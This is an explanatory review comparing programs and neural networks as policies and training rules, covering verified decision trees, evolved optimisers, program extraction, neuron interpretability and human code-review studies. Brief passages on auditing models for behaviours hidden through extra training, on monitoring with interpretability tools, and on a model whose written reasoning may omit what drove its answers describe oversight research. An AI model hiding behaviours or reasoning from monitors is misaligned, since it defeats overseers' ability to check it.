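| Simplified Pong, 31 nodes | After a repair, the paddle never misses | No friction, and the ball starts in the top half with a minimum vertical speed |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart, 3 nodes | The pole stays up | First ten time steps only, with a linear approximation of the physics |
| Balancing a pole on a cart, another 3-node tree | The system settles back to its balance point | Starts very close to balance, with a polynomial approximation of the physics |
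| Atari Pong, 769 nodes | Small changes in the game state don't change the action | Checked at five states |

The proof for simplified Pong covers games of any length. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and the paddle moves in a fixed way within each region defined by the tree's tests, so the researchers could describe every possible flight with linear equations and inequalities. They then used an automatic solver to search for a starting position in the top half from which the ball would fail to return there within 40 steps. If none exists, the ball always returns to the top half, where the same result applies again, so the paddle never misses.

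The solver found a failure in the tree, which had played perfectly in tests. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one node at the top of the tree with a safer action for that region. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. For each fix, the solver confirmed in under five seconds that no failures remained.

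The original network didn't have this fault, so copying had introduced it. A proof about the tree therefore doesn't apply to the network, and a user who wants the guarantee has to run the tree. The researchers couldn't tell whether the network had other faults.

In the pole-balancing task, a network and a tree both earned the maximum reward, but neither was stable in the engineer's sense of settling at the balance point, because the reward required only that the pole didn't fall. Getting a stable tree required a different teacher, a classical controller based on the equations of motion.

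Checking the Atari tree at one state took under three seconds. For a network that played the same game, the Reluplex tool took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of five states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. The comparison used 2017 tools for checking networks, so the exact gap is out of date.

VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot scored 4,014 points, close to the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through trees this deep by hand, even though each action follows from explicit rules. Smaller trees may be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't perform as well as possible for their size.

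### Lion, a training rule found by evolution

A policy determines how an agent acts, and a training rule determines how a network changes as it learns. One such rule is the optimiser, which turns the gradient for each weight into a change in that weight. People designed the most common optimisers, including AdamW, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient.

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for a better optimiser written as a program. The evolutionary search started with AdamW and inserted, deleted and changed lines at random, using 45 mathematical functions. Each new program trained small networks for up to 20 minutes, and the search kept building on the programs that did better. Starting with AdamW was important because the best of over two million random programs was still clearly worse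 than it.

The result was Lion, which needs two steps for each weight:

direction = sign(0.9 × momentum + 0.1 × gradient)

momentum = 0.99 × momentum + 0.01 × gradient

The momentum is a running average of past gradients. The sign function returns only +1 or −1, so every weight moves by the same amount, apart from a small pull towards zero. Lion stores one average per weight instead of two. It halved the number of chips needed to train one image model.

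Chen and colleagues produced those two lines by editing the evolved program, which they could do because it was code. The original also contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and three lines that were together equivalent to the sign function. They removed what made no difference and rewrote the rest. The search had also found two factors, 0.899 and 1.109, which multiply to give a momentum factor of about 0.997. They rounded these to 0.9 and 1.1, which gives 0.99, so the influence of old gradients fades about three times as fast in the published version.

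The candidates overfit even though they were short programs. As the search went on, they kept improving on the small training tasks but eventually got worse on a task about 500 times larger. In half of 50 runs, this happened early. The researchers had to test candidates on larger and larger tasks to find one that still performed well.

Lion raised the accuracy of one image model from 75.5% to 77.4% and matched AdamW with as little as a fifth of the computation in some tests. Google uses it in a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. On some large language and image-text datasets, it had no significant advantage. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates, which suggests that Lion's main idea wasn't a chance result. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the sign function can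 keep some models from converging. The paper describes a variant that replaces the sign function with a smooth arctangent, a change an engineer can make by editing one line.

Chen and colleagues argue that programs transfer to new tasks better than networks do, and they mention earlier neural optimisers that failed on large models. But they mainly compared Lion, the optimiser they found by program search, with optimisers designed by people. Their results show that a program found by search can generalise well, but not that a network found with the same effort would do worse.

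### A network that people rewrote as two lines

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to arrive at a formula, in an effort to improve PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that limits how much a policy can change in one update. PPO uses two numbers for each action: r, the action's new probability divided by its old one, and A, the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The researchers trained a small network to calculate a penalty from these numbers, starting close to PPO's penalty. They called the result Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO). They trained it on a single simulated robot, and it also beat PPO on most of the others.

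With only two inputs, they could draw the network's behaviour as a coloured map. They noticed two important patterns and wrote a formula that reproduced them:

- if A is positive or zero: penalty = max(0, (r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A / 2))
- if A is negative: penalty = max(0, log(r)A − 0.6 tanh(log(r)A / 0.6))

When an action turns out well, the gain from making it more likely is (r − 1)A. Subtracting the penalty leaves 2 tanh((r − 1)A / 2), which levels off at 2, so a single lucky result can't change the policy too much. When an action turns out badly, the logarithm makes the penalty grow without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the agent keeps trying the action now and then. The formula performed as well as the network. The researchers left out some sharp spikes in the network's map because including them didn't help.

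### Networks, formulas and code from a language model

Lion and LPO are success stories, and neither includes a direct contest between programs and networks. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, ran one. They produced training rules in several ways:

- They trained a network to act as the rule, as Lu and colleagues did.
- They distilled that network into a second network of the same size or smaller.
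- They distilled it into a formula, using an automatic search for formulas that match the network's outputs. This is *symbolic distillation*.
- They had a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write the rule as code, starting from a rule that people had designed. The model received a score for each attempt and then tried again.

Most of the rules were trained on a simulated robot or a set of small video games, and tested both there and on other tasks. The optimiser OPEN takes 20 inputs, including how far training has progressed and how active each neuron is.

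| Training rule | Best on the training tasks | Best on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO penalty, two underlying inputs | networks and formulas distilled from them | language model's code |
| Simple optimiser, 8 inputs | language model's code | language model's code |
| OPEN, 20 inputs | networks | networks |
| OPEN with memory | original network | language model's code |

The language model's code often generalised best, but mainly because it stayed close to the rule it started from. In one run on the PPO penalty, PPO scored 0.970. The model's first attempt crashed, and its second scored 0.975 and became the final rule. People developed PPO to work on many tasks, so a slight variation on it should too. The best code for OPEN with memory was likewise very similar to Adam, an optimiser closely related to AdamW, and got worse when the language model tried to use more of the inputs.

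Symbolic distillation gives a cleaner test of whether the form of a rule matters, because the formula and the second network copy the same teacher. On the PPO penalty, the two did about equally well, and both often generalised slightly better than the teacher. The small gain therefore seems to come from copying, which smooths out some of the teacher's quirks, rather than from writing the copy as a formula. Goldie and colleagues conclude that symbolic distillation is unlikely to improve performance, contrary to what Chen and colleagues suggested.

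With 20 inputs, formulas and code both failed badly. A formula that uses many inputs has to be long, and long formulas are hard to find, so the search returned formulas that were almost constant. One of the formulas it found for OPEN uses only two of the 20 inputs. One is random noise, and the other only scales that noise by a factor between 0.76 and 1. Anyone who reads the formula can work out that it can't train anything, because it doesn't use the direction of the gradient.

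Reading the language model's code for the same optimiser also reveals faults. One version multiplies each update by 1 minus the layer's depth, on a scale where the last layer has depth 1, so the last layer never changes. The code also divides by the neuron's activity plus one ten-millionth, so the weights leading to an inactive neuron can change enormously in one update. Goldie and colleagues had explained every input in the prompt, but the model, o3-mini, is a small one from early 2025, and current models would probably avoid such mistakes.

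The method also needs a good rule to start from. The researchers found no suitable starting point in the literature for another training rule, Learned Policy Gradient, so they had to leave out the language model. A rule with memory and 19 inputs would have needed over 380 variables, so they also left out symbolic distillation and used only networks.

The language model's optimisers had another advantage that makes their results on new tasks look better than they are. Their code includes a learning rate, which the researchers tuned separately for every task, including the supposedly new ones. For the optimisers without memory, the tuned values ranged from 0.00025 to 1.17. The neural optimisers had no learning rate to tune. This doesn't affect the results for the PPO penalty, where all the rules used the same tuned optimiser. For the other rules, a fairer test would give the networks an adjustable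 learning rate too, or tune the code's learning rate only on the training tasks.

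## Networks that work like programs, and programs extracted from networks

A program usually has three useful properties at once: it consists of separate instructions that can repeat and recombine, a computer can test it on examples, and people can read it. When a program generalises better than a network, any of these could be the reason. Some networks have the first two properties but no readable text, and some researchers have recovered readable code from trained networks. Both kinds of work help researchers find out which property produces which advantage.

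### A network that learns its own instructions

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes the Neural Language Interpreter (NLI), a network that learns its own small programming language. It trains only on tasks given as input-output examples. The language can have up to 512 instructions, which are numbered rather than named, and none of them does anything useful when training starts.

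NLI solves a task in four steps:

1. One part of the network, the inductor, reads the example pairs and gives every instruction a score for each place in the program.
2. The other part, the interpreter, starts with the new input, which is a list of symbols.
3. A small network takes the current list and the first instruction and produces a new list.
4. The same small network repeats this with each further instruction, and the last list is the answer. A "skip" instruction leaves the list unchanged, so a short program can fill a fixed number of places.

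An ordinary program contains either one instruction or another, so gradient training can't change an instruction in small steps. NLI therefore uses weighted mixtures of instructions. It adds random noise to the instructions' scores, divides them by a number called the temperature, and converts the results into shares that add up to 100%. If two instructions score 2 and 1, then without the noise their shares are 53% and 47% at a temperature of 8, and 88% and 12% at a temperature of 0.5. The temperature falls from 8 to 0.5 during training, so each mixture approaches a single choice. NLI does the same with the intermediate lists, so each item approaches a single symbol. A small penalty on the number of different instructions encourages reuse.

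The inductor's program is only a first guess. For a new task, NLI makes 1,024 randomly altered copies of the guess and improves each in 100 gradient steps, which adjust the program, but not the network's weights, to make the example outputs more likely. RobustFill could only keep or reject a program after running it on the examples, whereas NLI can also compute how to correct it. The final program is still slightly mixed, because the researchers run it without rounding it to single instructions.

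### Longer shifts and new combinations

Macfarlane and colleagues tested NLI on lists of 20 symbols. In two of the tests, the hidden rule moves every symbol some number of places to the left, and symbols that fall off the left end reappear on the right. In the third, training covers single operations, such as reversing the list or adding two to every item, and the test combines two or more of them. All the methods scored at least 95% on tasks like those in training. On the unfamiliar tasks, the percentages were:

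| Method | Trained on shifts of 1–5, tested on 6–10 | Trained on shifts of 7–9, tested on 1–3 | Trained on single operations, tested on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Direct prediction with test-time training | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Latent Program Network with gradient search | 3 | 0 | 29 |
| The same with discrete codes | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| NLI without search | 0 | 0 | 17 |
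| NLI with programs sampled from the inductor | 10 | 0 | 23 |
| NLI with gradient search | 99 | 100 | 91 |

The Latent Program Network, an earlier design, stores a whole program as one set of continuous numbers and runs it in a single pass. The competing networks performed worse with enough extra layers to match NLI's computation.

For the first test, Macfarlane and colleagues worked out what some of the learned instructions do. Instruction 231 shifts the list by one place and instruction 476 shifts it by two. For a shift of eight, which never occurred in training, the search found a program that uses instruction 231 four times and instruction 476 twice.

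The second test is harder to interpret. Macfarlane and colleagues describe it as extracting a basic operation from longer ones, because a network trained only on shifts of seven, eight and nine has to produce a shift of one. But a list of 20 wraps around, so three shifts of seven also make a shift of one. The paper lists the learned instructions only for the first test, but there is some indirect evidence that NLI did learn smaller steps. The penalty on different instructions helped in the second test but not in the first. Without the penalty, NLI could have given each of the three training shifts its own instruction, which would have been enough for the wrap-around solution.

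The researchers also removed parts of the design one at a time. The full system averaged 97% on the three tests. Without discrete instructions it scored 1%, without step-by-step execution 2%, and without the noisy rounding of intermediate lists 5%. The table shows that the search was just as important. On these tasks, generalisation came from reusable steps that the network applied one at a time and from corrections based on the examples. It didn't require code that people can read, which weakens the argument that a system must write symbolic programs to generalise well.

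NLI still needs a lot of computation to search for programs. For the combined operations, Macfarlane and colleagues used 8,192 starting points, or about 819,000 gradient steps per task. With 20 known operations, there are only about 168,000 programs of up to four operations, so a computer could try them all. They didn't compare gradient search with an exhaustive search over the learned instructions. Gradient search would have a clearer advantage in a larger language, where trying every program is impossible, but they name the computation it requires as the main obstacle to harder tasks.

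They also tested NLI on DeepCoder, a set of list-processing tasks. NLI was competitive with ExeDec, the older system that TIIPS beat on unfamiliar combinations, even though ExeDec learned from correct programs and NLI only from inputs and outputs. NLI did better than the Latent Program Network on longer programs and new combinations of concepts, but worse when the test reversed the usual order of operations or gave a familiar operation a new function.

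NLI's language is much weaker than Python. An instruction can't take a number, so "shift by k" has to be built from repeated smaller shifts, and a program can't use an "if" to choose between two actions. Its programs are also hard to audit. A person can find out what instruction 231 does only by watching it work, and the tests covered only lists of 20 symbols. In Python, a reader can see from the expression `x[1:] + x[:1]` that it shifts a list of any length by one place.

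### Houdini: readable structure around neural parts

In *HOUDINI* (Valkov, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2018), people wrote the language that connects a program's parts, and small neural networks do the computation inside each part. In one task, the program receives a grid of photographs of speed-limit signs and must find the lowest-penalty route to every cell, where lower speed limits carry higher penalties. It applies one network to every photograph to estimate its penalty, then applies a second network ten times to each cell and its neighbours. The second network learned to approximate the main step of Bellman-Ford, a standard route-finding method. That step checks whether going through a neighbour would give a lower total penalty than the best route found so far.

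A reader can see from the code that there are ten rounds of updates, but not what happens inside each network. The code also made the search much easier, because every part has a type, which specifies what data it accepts and returns, and Houdini considers only combinations whose types match. In one counting task, this cut the number of candidate programs with six parts from 6,474,938 to 175.

Houdini can also reuse parts. It learned the update step on grids of handwritten digits and then applied it to street signs. Its typical error was 3.31, compared with 6.05 for a recurrent network that reused earlier weights. A simpler method, which used the structure of a good Houdini program and kept nearly all the weights from the previous task, did better still, at 2.08. In this case, the structure Houdini found was valuable, but its choice of which parts to reuse was not the best.

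### Turning a trained network into code

An engineer who has a trained network may want to replace it with code or find out what it does. Symbolic distillation, which produced formulas for training rules, copies only the network's outputs. Some researchers instead examine the network's weights and internal states.

One of the clearest examples of a network that works like a program is a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. It is trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorises those pairs and gets the others wrong, but much later in training it suddenly starts to get the others right. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what it had learned.

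The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. It then gives every possible answer c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for several whole numbers k. Take 100 + 20, for which the right answer is 7. Since 100 + 20 − 7 = 113, the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1 for every k. For a wrong answer, the cosines differ and partly cancel out, so the right answer gets the highest score.

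A programmer would write `(a + b) % 113`, which gives the same answers as the network by a different method. An extracted program can match a network's outputs, its method or both. The difference hardly matters here, because a computer can check all 12,769 input pairs. When there are too many inputs to check, a program that matches the network's outputs on tested cases, but not its method, may give different outputs on other cases. For instance, the decision tree that VIPER copied from a Pong network had a fault that the network didn't have.

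Nanda and colleagues did this work by hand, but in 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues automated a version of it for small recurrent networks in a system called MIPS. MIPS first trains a network on the task and simplifies it. It then converts the network's internal states into whole numbers and records in a table how each input symbol changes them. It searches for a formula that reproduces the table and writes the result as Python. A network that has learned parity needs only two states, 0 for even and 1 for odd. Its table has four entries, all reproduced by the single line `state = state ^ bit`, where `^` gives 1 if the two values differ.

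MIPS produced working programs for 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. GPT-4 solved 30 when asked to write the code directly, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. MIPS does not learn from human code, so these 13 show that training a network can uncover a rule that a language model misses. However, GPT-4 is now an old model. The researchers also chose tasks that a recurrent network can learn, so 52% is not an estimate of how often extraction would work on networks in general.

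The approach depends on a table small enough to describe briefly. Symbolic distillation hit a similar limit with training rules that have many inputs. Extracting a program from a small network can combine the network's ability to learn from data with code that people can check, but these results don't yet extend to networks the size of a language model.

### Is training already a search for programs?

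The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) proposes that training a network is a search for simple programs, even though nobody designed it that way. The modular addition network is also evidence for this broader idea. If it is correct, programs and networks would differ less than they appear to.

The essay compares training with Solomonoff induction, an ideal learning method from the 1960s that considers every program that fits the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. It has strong theoretical guarantees, but no computer can carry it out. The hypothesis is that gradient training arrives at similar results in a practical amount of time. The essay offers several kinds of evidence:

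- Some networks contain parts that combine like the parts of a program. In the image network InceptionV1, a car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which in turn combine simpler shapes and edges. The network uses the same edge detectors for faces and buildings.
- A network with enough weights to memorise random labels still generalises when the labels are real. Its size alone can't explain this, so something must steer training towards a simple rule when one exists.
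- Approximating an arbitrary function of a million pixels would take an impossible number of neurons. Networks manage with far fewer, so the functions they learn must break down into simpler parts.
- Networks with different designs and starting weights often develop similar internal representations.

The essay also suggests how training could favour simplicity. If some neurons never become active, for example, a large network can behave like a smaller one, and many settings of the unused weights produce the same behaviour. The gradient is zero in directions that don't change the behaviour, so once training reaches such a region it tends to stay there. The essay presents this as a hypothesis and a research programme, and says there is not yet even a precise definition of a "program" inside continuous weights.

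In the discussion below the essay, one reader objected that gradient training can miss short rules. Networks can learn the parity of k secret bits out of n, but they need roughly n^k steps, which is a million for three bits out of 100 and 10^20 for ten. The reader also described an image task whose answer is the parity of several simple yes-or-no judgements about pictures. Training worked for up to 20 pictures with labels for the separate judgements, but stopped working at about four without those labels.

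The essay's author agreed that training differs from Solomonoff induction here and added a stronger example. Pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random, can have short programs, and a network could contain one. But training can't find them in a reasonable time, because a method that could would also break modern cryptography.

This fits the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, in which trained networks failed on ten secret bits. Gradient training seems to find short programs mainly when part of the program already reduces the error. Writing code overcame this limitation on parity but not on SHA-256.

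Another reader pointed out that a network already is a program in the ordinary sense, and that all networks of the same design have the same length. Training would then be a search for simple functions, not short programs. The author replied that there is a level between the weights and the function, like the circuit an engineer configures on a general-purpose chip. Two networks can compute the same function with different circuits and respond differently to further training. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis depend on the concept that is still undefined.

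The same reader noted that the choice of architecture and training data makes a large difference in practice, which would be odd if training favoured short programs of any kind. For example, recurrent networks have learned parity for inputs of any length, but transformers haven't. The rule is equally simple in both cases, so what matters is how simple a rule is for a particular type of network.

A reader with a doctorate in program synthesis made the more basic complaint that the term already has an established meaning. Seeing networks as programs seemed almost obvious to this reader, who expected trained networks to resemble biological systems, modular in many ways but with "a lot of crazy coupling and fragility". On this view, training finds fairly simple solutions but rarely the simplest.

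If the hypothesis is right, it weakens the claim that programs generalise better than networks, because a well-trained network may contain the same rule as a program. It weakens the claim that programs are easier to audit much less, because an auditor can't use a program they can't find among billions of weights.

### How much of a network people can read

Researchers trying to understand neural networks have often started with single neurons, but for years many of these seemed to make no sense. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts.

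In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks. Early researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same network size and training data. As a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately.

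In a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues describe neurons as sparse (only a few matter at a time), predictable and easy to describe briefly. In one test, they used a language model with 35 billion weights that sends each token through a selection of its sub-networks. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons selected in each layer and switched off the rest, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

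inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed was about 20 times as high. Larger networks may therefore have neurons that are just as clear and still give an auditor far more to read.

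How clear a neuron looks also depends on whether a researcher examines what activates it or what it contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both when a prompt asks about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron's contribution is the same. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

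Neurons that people can describe are already useful for some checks. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model through extra training.

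Describing neurons is still much less than recovering a program. If one neuron in ten has no single main role, and that rate holds among the 320 most active neurons in each layer, about 32 of them would be unclear. The auditor would also have to work out how the clear neurons interact. A test that tolerates a small rise in average error can also miss neurons that matter only in rare cases, which are often the cases an auditor most wants to find.

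Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms fully, but this has proved difficult. It now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses these tools for monitoring but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main line of defence.

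One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Its written reasoning may therefore leave out more of what led to an answer. This strengthens the case for asking models to write programs. The computer runs only the code, so the code contains the full rule that produces each output, even if the model's reasons for choosing that program remain hidden.

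## Whether people can read and check generated programs

A program that contains the full rule for every output helps an auditor only if the auditor can work out what the rule does. Researchers use "interpretable" for several different abilities, and a program may give a reader one without the others.

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a good small example, a decision tree that steers drones over a simulated wildfire. Each drone receives its distances from two fires and can fly north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. The best tree checks only the distances to the north and west, and flies only in those two directions. With the tree in front of them, a reader can:

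- predict a drone's next move by following the tests;
- find a fault, because a drone that overshoots a fire can't turn back;
- repair the fault by adding tests for the south and east;
- understand why the tree works anyway, which is that fires in this simulator always spread from the southeast to the northwest.

The reason in the last point isn't in the tree. A reader has to know how the simulator works.

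| Ability | Test with people | Substitute without people |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Show an input and ask for the output | Measure the program's size and running time |
| Finding a fault | Plant errors and count how many people find | Ask a language model to review the code |
| Repairing | Ask for a fix, then run tests that the person hasn't seen | Run the same tests on an automatic fix |
| Understanding | Ask what the code is for and how it works | Have one language model explain the code and another rebuild it |

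### Predicting the next action

The 2019 paper also reports a user study in which fifteen people received three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network. For each policy, they worked out by hand what it would do in five situations. They rated the tree and the list as more usable and interpretable than the network, and finished faster with each of them.

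The network was far simpler than a real one because the researchers had reduced its weights to on-or-off values and removed its activation functions to spare participants the arithmetic. When the participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. However, the study's hypotheses concern ratings and time, so it supports the claim that trees are less tiring to trace more strongly than the claim that people trace them more accurately.

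The readable tree also differed from the policy the researchers had trained. During training, each test in the tree gave a graded answer that mixed both branches, and the researchers then converted these into yes-or-no tests. The conversion barely lowered the score on the pole task. On a spacecraft-landing task, the average score fell from 97.9 to −88.0, while a neural network scored 87.7.

*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) reports a small study of logic programs extracted from robots' neural networks. People used the programs to choose between two possible answers about a robot's behaviour, and did better than the 50% expected from guessing. The paper calls this a minimal experiment.

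A larger study shows that a person can predict a program's action correctly without understanding the reason for it. *ReShap* (2026) trained a decision tree to copy a network that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and asked 50 people to infer the tree's action in four situations. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network calculates from the screen, and nobody knows what they stand for. In one worked example, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, so the tree picks action 7. About 99.7% of the training cases that reached this point had the same action. A reader can follow this rule by comparing numbers, without learning anything about Ms. Pac-Man.

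The same method gives a very different result on the spacecraft task, where the inputs are physical quantities. In a sample path, the tree checks that the craft is falling, that it isn't turning much to one side, and that it is falling fairly fast, then fires the main engine. A reader can recognise this decision as sensible.

Two details make the Ms. Pac-Man study hard to interpret. The published questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree starts by testing feature 13. *ReShap* also prints its trees cut down to three levels, while the reported scores come from the full trees. A reader who predicts the printed tree's output perfectly may therefore still be wrong about the full tree's output.

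### Scores that need no human readers

User studies are expensive, so many papers skip them. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents programs that schedule factory jobs and describes them as more interpretable than neural networks, but leaves user studies to future work. One of its rules adds up five weighted measurements and picks a scheduling method if the total is positive.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of interpretability that a computer can calculate. It builds on Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Lipton's term "simulatability" covers both working out a single action and reading the whole policy. Kohler and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the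 first task by how long a computer takes to choose an action, and the difficulty of the second by the policy's size in bytes. VIPER's tree with 9,757 nodes shows the difference between the tasks, since a person could trace one decision through it but would hardly read all of it.

For a fair comparison, they first "unfold" every policy into plain Python with no loops or array operations. One example drives a car with a weak engine out of a valley. With clearer names than in the original, it calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

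```
push_left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
no_push    = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.630
push_right = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054
```

At position −0.5, with the car rolling left at 0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the car pushes left. If it is rolling right at the same speed, the highest score is 0.60, for pushing right. Each prediction takes six multiplications. After working out a few predictions, a reader may notice that the car usually pushes in the direction it is already moving, which builds up enough speed to escape.

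Kohler and colleagues measured policies from a collection of about 40,000, all of which copied larger networks. Trees ran quickly, but small networks sometimes took up less space than trees with a similar number of parameters. In a spacecraft-landing task, a small network offered the best compromise between score and readability, while in Pong a tree did. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, a video game with 180 input values.

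The results agree with some findings from earlier user studies, such as that people understand trees more easily than equations. But replacing "velocity" with "feature 13" would make a policy much harder to understand while hardly changing its size or running time. These measurements indicate how much work a reader faces, but little about what the reader would learn from reading the policy.

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, try to measure something closer to understanding. One copy of GPT-4 explains a program in everyday language, without going through it line by line. A second copy, which sees only the explanation, writes a new program. A third checks the explanation for programming jargon. The score is how closely the new program's behaviour matches the original's in the best of five attempts.

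The method was first tested on ten short C programs for jobs such as sorting and calculating square roots. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten, but none of the versions that had won a contest for deliberately unreadable code. The next test used policies for a strategy game, with added lines that don't affect what the policy does. The table shows how often the original and rebuilt policies chose the same action.

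| Policies | Original code | Some useless lines added | More useless lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 generated by a search | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| 10 written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

A policy picked at random from the same generated collection matched the original 73.3% of the time. So when 23 useless lines were added to a short program, GPT-4's explanation was no better than a random pick from that collection. Useless lines are a realistic problem, because the evolved program behind the Lion optimiser also contained several before people cleaned it up.

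No people read the code in these tests. Bashir and colleagues point out that a language model may know more about strategy games than the intended readers, or less about an unusual programming language. They regard user studies as the gold standard. Their results nonetheless show that a program can be fully symbolic and very hard to explain.

### Finding planted errors

Experiments on finding faults are more informative because the researchers know exactly which faults are present. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone and another with the help of a language model, Qwen3-32B. For a third task, they only read the description. The tasks were to remove a line break, calculate grades and calculate invoices.

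The researchers then introduced four or five errors into the code, for example by replacing a plus with a minus or shifting a number by one, and asked the participants to find them by reading. They hadn't mentioned this task beforehand, so that nobody would study the code more closely than usual.

| Code | Errors found | Average time | Wrongly marked places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 3 of 127 |
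| Written with the language model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 4 of 116 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 17 of 134 |

Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own work, compared with 34% of the errors they found in code they had produced with the model.

A person who reviews code from an AI agent is usually in the situation described in the last row. Participants in that situation missed a third of the errors, even though their task was easier than most real reviews. The code was a single method, and they had a description of what it should do and knew that it contained errors.

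Participants were only partly aware of how much they understood. Eighteen of 33 rated their understanding of the code they wrote with the model the same as their understanding of their own code. One participant found the unseen code easier to follow and took this as a sign that people write clearer code, but a language model had also written the unseen code.

### Judging a one-line claim about a function

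People would have less to read if they checked a short statement about the code instead of the code itself. One such statement is an assertion, a line that stops the program with an error if a condition is false. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers a series of functions, each with an assertion by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 about the function's result.

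The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the wrong ones as wrong. At those rates, if half of a set of assertions were wrong, about 41% of the ones they accepted would be wrong, so their review would improve the set only slightly. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or not.

The hardest error to spot concerned a function that returns the items two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Slightly shortened, the wrong assertion was:

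`assert ret == sorted([x for x in l1 if x in l2 and ret.count(x) == 1])`

For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1]. The assertion keeps both copies of 1 from the first list, so it compares [1] with [1, 1] and reports an error. The condition `ret.count(x) == 1` counts repeats in the wrong list, although it looks as if it removes them. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% accepted the correct one. The pattern was reversed for another function, where 82% rejected the wrong assertion and only 18% accepted the correct one.

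Explanations in English didn't help, even when accurate. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% with no explanation, and confidence rose. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, though the rise in confidence probably wasn't. When a language model explains its own code, a fluent summary may therefore reassure readers without helping them find mistakes.

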